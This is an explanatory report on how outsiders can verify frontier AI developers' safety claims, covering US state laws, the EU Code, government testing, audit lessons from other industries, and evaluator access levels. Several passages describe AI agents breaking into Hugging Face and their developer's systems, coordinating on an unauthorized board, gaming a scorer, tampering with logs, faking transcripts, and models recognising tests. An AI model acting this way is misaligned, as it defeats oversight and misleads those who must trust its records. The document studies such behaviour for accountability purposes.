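A company could abuse the system by asking for more secrecy than it needs or by looking for a lenient reviewer. Under the proposal, the panel can move evidence to the public tier, and the conference picks the reviewers and rejects papers that claim confidentiality in bad faith. Unless a law or a determined customer prevents it, the company can still skip the conference and publish its claims on its own website, where most system cards appear.

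Independent reviewers are hard to find, because many people who understand these tests have worked with the companies. The proposal excludes anyone who has written a paper with the submitters in the past five years or had a funding relationship with their organization in the past two. People also move around in this field. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, had one writer who has since joined Anthropic, another who has joined the state office that receives companies' filings, and an adviser who now works at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but strict conflict rules would further shrink the small pool of reviewers.

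Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per cycle and estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each. The estimate looks too low for a serious safety argument, since the six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case spent roughly 600 hours on it in total.

Companies of this size can pay for even a 600-hour review. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the states' training threshold by 2027. One such review of each model would take 18,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Reviewing several kinds of risk might take several times as many hours. Finding enough qualified people without ties to the companies is harder than paying for the reviews.

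### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's rewrite of its weapons threshold would probably need a justification.

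A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require developers to disclose prompts, the number of attempts or the elicitation method, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

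A developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This preserves the evidence for an investigator, but the developer doesn't have to send the original to anyone in the meantime.

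Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban applies beyond official reports, so it seems to cover interviews and blog posts. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The FTC's rule for advertising is stricter, because even a true claim violates it if the advertiser has no evidence.

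**Penalties.** Only the state's attorney general can sue for these violations, and each carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The ban on false statements about risk also applies to smaller developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition doesn't mention automated AI research, the subject of Anthropic's disputed judgment in September 2026, so a developer could argue that its data on research speed falls outside the law unless it relates to one of the listed dangers.

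### Whether anyone can check a filed report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, first outlined the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. Singer and colleagues point to several early choices that will affect how well this works, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports.

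The level of detail probably matters most to someone trying to check a report. Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We assess biological risks before release." Almost any assessment would satisfy that. If the company instead promises to give the release version ten attempts at each virology task, with safeguards off, and to treat a score above 50% as crossing the threshold, an investigator with the test logs could check this quickly. But SB 53 penalizes companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to prefer the vaguer promise. Officials could counter this by explaining how much detail they expect.

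They also need a way to learn when a promise has been broken. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is mostly right, because the emergency office receives summaries, which rarely contain enough information for it to find errors in them.

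Incident reports could help, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report one. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models may not have met either condition.

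In their November 2026 recommendations, Singer and colleagues urge California to build its evaluation capacity, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

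### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two laws have similar rules on redaction. BillTrack50 (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

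New York's reports could be easier to check than California's for two reasons. New York requires developers to describe their measures in detail, while California requires them to describe only their approach, according to the reference article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York's Department of Financial Services will also have broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If companies file empty summaries, the department may be able to specify what a summary must contain without a new law.

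Illinois enacted a frontier AI safety law in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that its framework and audit requirements start a year later.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text one chamber passed, gives auditors unredacted copies of everything a company publishes under the law. The company can require auditors to read these copies on site and forbid copying or note-taking. It must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

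That version also lets the company redact the copy it gives state officials, so the auditor could be the only outsider to have seen everything. The auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. A provision more useful to outside researchers requires companies to provide machine-readable risk summaries, which would be easier to compare and check for omissions.

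*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, since tests go out of date in months, but a weaker reason not to require basic facts such as the model version, the safeguards in place and the number of attempts, which readers will need whatever the test.

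### The European approach

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These rules began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

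Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a model report covering its risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or unless the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. It publishes summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

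| | In force | What the public gets | What officials get | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York | January 2027 | Framework and transparency reports | Disclosure statements, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Framework, transparency reports, redacted audit | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 72 hours | Annual compliance audit |
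| EU, under the Code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries where needed | Full model report | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also contrasts California's public reports with the EU's filings to regulators. The two approaches can help each other. Many people can read a Californian report and notice an odd claim, but they can't demand the evidence behind it. The EU's AI Office can demand evidence, and it can compare the public report with the company's filing to check whether the company is more reassuring in public. But if the office says nothing publicly, outsiders learn little from the fact that a company has filed.

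### Secret tests by governments

Governments keep test methods secret too. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give US officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq, the order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the framework would cover. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

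A Lawfare analysis in October questioned how voluntary the arrangement was. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a fault, officials had decided the danger was smaller than they first thought, or the two sides had made a deal.

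Suppose officials announce that a model has passed a secret test. They have some advantages over the company's own testers, since they may know classified details about weapons and don't earn money from the model's sales. But a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals also has a reason to approve their models. If 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones would pass, a pass should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to about 76%. If every model would pass, the result is no evidence of safety. A reader who doesn't know which case is closer to the truth should become only a little more confident. A failure would usually deserve more weight, particularly if it hurt a company the government wanted to succeed.

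The verdict also covers only what officials tested. Tam's *United States* describes the federal framework as one for cybersecurity evaluations, so a pass would be poor evidence that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon.

A government could make its verdicts much more useful without helping an attacker. It could state the model version, the risks it examined, the length of the test, and whether the safeguards were on. It could also publish how many models it had tested and how many failed or needed changes. AISI disclosed many such details about its Zero Energy test.

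Federal secrecy can also limit state disclosure. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement could keep some results out of a state report.

### The case for withholding, and some remedies

Companies should share some evidence only with a few vetted reviewers. If a company published which of ten routes to a biological weapon its model could help with, an attacker would know where to start, even without seeing the model's answers.

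Disclosure can also leave the public with fewer useful tests. Later models may memorize published questions, and a company might run fewer tests to avoid disclosing expensive methods that rivals could copy. Laws can reduce the second problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as report on them.

These reasons rarely justify withholding everything. The simplest way to recover part of what readers lose is a summary, but the rules need to specify what it contains. California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough, so a company could write several pages under those headings without telling a reader much. A required field such as "number of attempts per task" is harder to fill with generalities.

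A redaction log lists each deletion separately. An entry might read, "Three measures of research speed, trade secret, seen unredacted by METR, for release in September 2027." This reveals very little, but readers can see which conclusion depends on the missing material and whether anyone independent has read it. SB 53 already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, so a log would mostly standardize how they do it.

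Delayed disclosure suits evidence that becomes less sensitive over time, such as details of a software flaw that maintainers have patched or questions from a retired test. Figures on research speed may be little use to a competitor after a year or two. But a recipe for a pathogen never becomes safe to publish. Late disclosure also can't undo a bad decision to release a model, though a company that has committed to a publication date knows that outsiders will eventually compare its claims with the evidence.

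## How other industries check products whose workings are secret

Confidential review is only as good as the reviewer's access, skill and independence. Other industries learned this from products whose workings buyers couldn't see, including a hospital alarm, a blood test, a car and an airliner.

### A secret alarm and a hospital's own records

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes so doctors can start treatment sooner. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic kept the model proprietary and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine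 patients*, Epic said its customers could find accuracy figures and training details on a customer website.

Researchers at the University of Michigan could test a proprietary sepsis prediction model without seeing inside it, because the university's hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

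The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic calculated its figures by identifying sepsis from billing codes and dating its onset to when doctors intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A later study, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests that the model may partly have been picking up doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered, and a model that does this can score well without telling doctors anything new.

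One hospital's result isn't enough to show how a product performs elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the same sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022 and reported 0.83 to 0.86 for it. This time outside researchers got broadly similar results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 patient visits. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. More than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August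 2025, and the new model's good results don't apply to them.

### Famous names and no comparison

Theranos, a California start-up, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It treated its device as a trade secret and published no peer-reviewed comparison with an ordinary laboratory. But its board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, it had a partnership with the pharmacy chain Walgreens, and investors valued it at about $9 billion.

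A skeptical partner could have checked Theranos's blood tests without learning how the device worked, by drawing blood from 100 people, sending coded samples to Theranos and to an established laboratory, and comparing the results. Theranos avoided the kind of review that new drugs get, because the FDA generally didn't examine tests that a laboratory developed for its own use.

In October 2015 the reporter John Carreyrou, relying partly on former employees, revealed in *The Wall Street Journal* that Theranos ran most of its tests on machines bought from other companies. A former employee, Erika Cheung, had also complained to federal laboratory regulators. Their inspectors found problems that they said put patients in immediate jeopardy. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its device. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. At trial she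 admitted adding the drug company Pfizer's logo to a report that Theranos had written.

The endorsers may have been sincere, but few of them knew much about laboratory medicine, while the employees had seen the test results. A buyer should therefore ask what an endorser examined, and a regulator should make it safe for employees to report what they saw.

### Software that detected the test

Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and they passed the official laboratory tests. Its software detected when a car was in a laboratory, where the wheels turn but nobody steers, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the emission controls worked during official tests but not in ordinary driving.

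The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three of them and wasn't trying to catch Volkswagen cheating. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the engineers used portable equipment on routes around California and drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers. They also tested two of the cars in the state regulator's laboratory.

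On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the Volkswagen results on the test equipment. The project had only about $69,000 in funding, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

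Outside engineers with modest funding found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's diesel emissions, but their measurements didn't reveal the cause. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of those engineers, dates the tests to spring 2013 and Volkswagen's admission to September 3, 2015. In between, the company offered a recall that didn't solve the problem. It confessed only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its diesels for the next year without an explanation.

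AI models that notice when they are being tested pose a similar problem, except that nobody has to program them to notice. The equivalent of a road test would be to examine how a model behaves in real use. That is harder than measuring exhaust because it involves customers' private conversations and because the worst failures may be very rare.

### Certification by the maker's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some certification work on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. Aviation had an excellent safety record for decades under this system, but the Boeing 737 MAX exposed weaknesses in it.

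Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines and added software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down. The company maintained that pilots of older 737s would need little extra training. Late in development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and act on a reading from a single sensor. FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know how much the system had changed, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

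After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators traced the problem to MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

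It can make sense for a company's employees to do some of a regulator's work, since they often know the product best. But the FAA needed to hear about important changes from someone whose career didn't depend on keeping the project on schedule. Congress later gave the agency more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf. An AI evaluator can also miss important changes if it tests an early snapshot of a model and the developer then gives the released version more tools or weaker safeguards.

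### Sealed software and hidden photographs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face-recognition software whose workings are secret. Companies send NIST the software in a form that the agency can run without seeing how it works, and NIST runs it on photographs that the companies never see.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives NIST's rules for testing companies' face recognition software. NIST first runs the software on a few sample images to check that its output matches what the company got on its own computers. These images needn't resemble the ones in the real test. The software may not learn from the test images or contact any server. If NIST catches the software trying to contact a server, NIST stops all of that company's tests, deletes its reports on the company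 and may announce the violation. Otherwise NIST publishes the software's error rates next to those of competitors.

A company can usually submit software to NIST's face technology tests only once every four months, partly so that it can't keep adjusting the product to suit the hidden images. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST page updated in 2025, still lists that limit. Under the same rule, Meta would have needed more than eight years to try the 27 versions of Llama 4 that it reportedly tested on Chatbot Arena.

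NIST tests face recognition algorithms for free and accepts them from organizations anywhere in the world, according to its *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. Because so many companies take part, NIST could compare nearly 200 algorithms in 2019 for differences between demographic groups. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, though the gap varied widely between algorithms. A buyer could use that comparison without learning any company's secrets.

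The scheme still has gaps. A company can decline to take part, or send NIST a better version of its product than the one it sells. Good results on passport photographs also don't guarantee good results on security camera images taken in dim light.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike NIST, which doesn't depend on face-recognition companies for its income, most private auditors get their income from the companies they check. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing that arrangement makes auditors more honest.

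The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, and many paid less than it would have cost to take the pollution readings. Auditors could lose their license for false reports, but the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 factories and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new scheme:

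- They randomly assigned each factory an auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end, the same colleges secretly re-checked a sample of them too, so the researchers could compare both groups' audits with independent readings. This table combines their estimates for all pollutants.

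| | Old system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Largest possible share of "within the limit" reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particles in smoke fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that were good enough to pass without attracting attention. The new scheme reduced the clustering just below the limit but didn't eliminate it.

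Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

Average pollution from factories in the new scheme also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings account for part of the effect, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

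Accurate audits changed behavior mainly where factories had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300. They can't say how much each part of the scheme contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. They also can't rule out that auditors and re-checkers would have begun to collude after the two years ended.

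### Bias without false readings

Sponsors can influence results without anyone faking anything. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions that favored the sponsor's product, and 1.27 times as likely to report favorable efficacy results. If 60% of the other studies had favorable conclusions, about 80% of the sponsored ones would.

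Standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding, though their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the difference could have arisen without bias, since companies may choose to test their most promising products. Cochrane also rates the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Still, a reader can't assume that a sponsored AI evaluation is neutral just because its methods look sound. The sponsor may have influenced which question the evaluators asked or what they compared the product with.

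### What changed after Enron

Financial auditing had a similar conflict of interest. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in its accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost a valuable client by auditing strictly.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The profession had largely supervised itself before then. Auditors now have to consider that an inspector may review their files, much as Gujarat's auditors had to expect a second reading.

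But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't adopt the idea. Inspections can also fail if auditors learn in advance which audits will be inspected. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and revised some of the paperwork beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

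### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NIST's tests and the Gujarat audits differ in most respects, but they share several features that the failed checks lacked.

| Feature | NIST | Gujarat's new scheme | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can't pick a lenient checker | One public tester for everyone | Random assignment | Few evaluators have the necessary skills |
| The checker's pay doesn't depend on a favorable result | Public funding | Flat fee, then bonuses for accuracy | Evaluators may also depend on the company for access |
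| Nobody can prepare for the exact check | Hidden photographs | Surprise re-checks of auditors | Models can detect tests |
| The checker can compare results with the truth | Known identities | A second pollution reading | Nobody can measure the risk of a rare disaster directly |
| Bad results have consequences | Public comparison with competitors | Closure or loss of utilities | Often only publicity |

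The hardest problem is probably that when two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon, they can't settle it with a measurement, the way a second engineer can by putting a probe in the same chimney. Re-checks would work better for narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran the test it described and reported every result.

Random assignment is also less useful when there are few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of organizations can examine a leading AI model in depth, and some of them have worked with the same developers for years.

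Findings about AI also go out of date faster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks when a developer changes a model or people use it differently. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding is valid and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test or audit AI and could gain from more demand for audits, but the Epic and Boeing cases support them on this point.

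The paper treats older industries as imperfect models. Food safety, for example, relies on farmers, processors and government inspectors testing at different stages, and on more than a century of research into what to test for. Even so, in 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, which sent thousands of babies to the hospital. Many Chinese parents avoided domestic milk for at least a decade afterward, including milk from companies that had done nothing wrong. A competitor's failure could hurt careful AI developers in the same way, so they have their own reason to want strict checks on their competitors.

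## Getting an independent check of an AI developer

Anyone who arranges an outside check of an AI developer must decide what to examine, who the evaluators are, what access they need, who pays them, who controls publication and when the findings expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers influence most of these choices today, usually through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

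### What to examine

An evaluator with the test logs could probably find out within days whether a company ran its biology tests with the safeguards off and reported every result. Nobody can check whether the company is "safe", because that question is too vague.

A question can also be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one part of a company's work as if it were the whole. An evaluator might show that a model refuses dangerous requests on the public website, yet learn nothing about a version that staff use without the same safeguards, or about how easily someone could steal the model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. No single evaluator has to cover all four, but evaluators should list the ones they leave out.

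An independent check should include unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

### How much access evaluators need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides external access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

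With *black-box* access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, evaluators can retrain the model and examine all of its internal activity.

Each increase in access makes new tests possible. By the rule of three, an evaluator who can only read answers would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing an answer that appears once in 1,000. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely a particular wording is without waiting for it to appear. With white-box access, an evaluator can check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that the model normally hides. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box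 access because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over.

Evaluators need information as much as access to the model. If they know which tests the company has already run and how its safeguards work, they can concentrate on what the company missed. They also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which left little room to fix a faulty test and run it again. The longest evaluation period in their scheme is more than 20 business days.

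They combine model access and information into three access levels. The last column of this table is an inference from their definitions.

| Access level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | Nearly everything about the model's training and the company's own tests |
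| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability | The accuracy of what the company tells them, and internal activity they can't see |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results | Whether the records are complete, and whether customers will get the same model |

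The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. A company could argue for a weaker reading, though.

More access also creates risks for the company. Evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a leaked account of how to get past the model's safeguards would help attackers. An evaluator who works with several companies might also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file evaluators open, and reading rooms on the company's premises.

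Attackers can target evaluators too. METR's *Updates* discloses that in 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company about to share its most valuable secrets with an evaluator can reasonably ask about such incidents.

### How much rests on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while access levels describe what evaluators receive. Full access to a model does not guarantee high confidence, since an evaluator with that access might still accept the company's description of its security without checking it.

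| Assurance level | What the auditor does | What still rests on the company's word | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, as the best current evaluators do | Much of the information behind the conclusion | Recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information and assesses risks across the company | Less, but still some important statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
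| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's statements for granted | Enough that serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out serious deception | Nothing that would materially change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

No auditor can therefore promise today that a leading AI company hasn't deceived them about something important. An audit at a lower level is still useful, because most mistakes in safety reports probably don't involve deception. An auditor who reads the records can find a test the company ran badly or a result it misread. But a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell whether the auditor spent months with internal records or a week with a chatbot and a questionnaire.

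Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. The title is a good warning about that promise, because an evaluator with an office and a company laptop may have looked at very little. Useful questions are which records the evaluator examined, what they would have expected to find if the company's claim were false, and whether they looked for it.

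### Six days at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running under reduced safeguards and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate the models' behavior.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an independent check of OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at the company but spent six there over three visits, the last in mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

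OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and the researchers set out to answer seven specific questions. They didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so their report isn't evidence that the fixes work.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had posted on an unauthorized message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and they warn that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable. For example, their software had trouble distinguishing messages about tricking the test's automated scorer from messages about tampering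 with logs, so they combined the two categories in a chart.

The extra visits improved the findings. After the first one, the researchers asked how OpenAI had put the data together. After the second, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had helped organize the others. They would not have corrected this mistake if they had stopped after the planned two days.

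The agents had also made some of the evidence unreliable by tampering with it. They had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found successful fakes, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The true share could be higher, since some fakes may have gone undetected.

### What a reader can check

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details about the length of the transcripts. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

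Readers can check some of METR's reasoning. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Readers can calculate from this that the share among all the agents was probably between about 17% and 48%. They can also judge whether the quoted passages support METR's account of why agents joined the attack, though METR chose which passages to quote.

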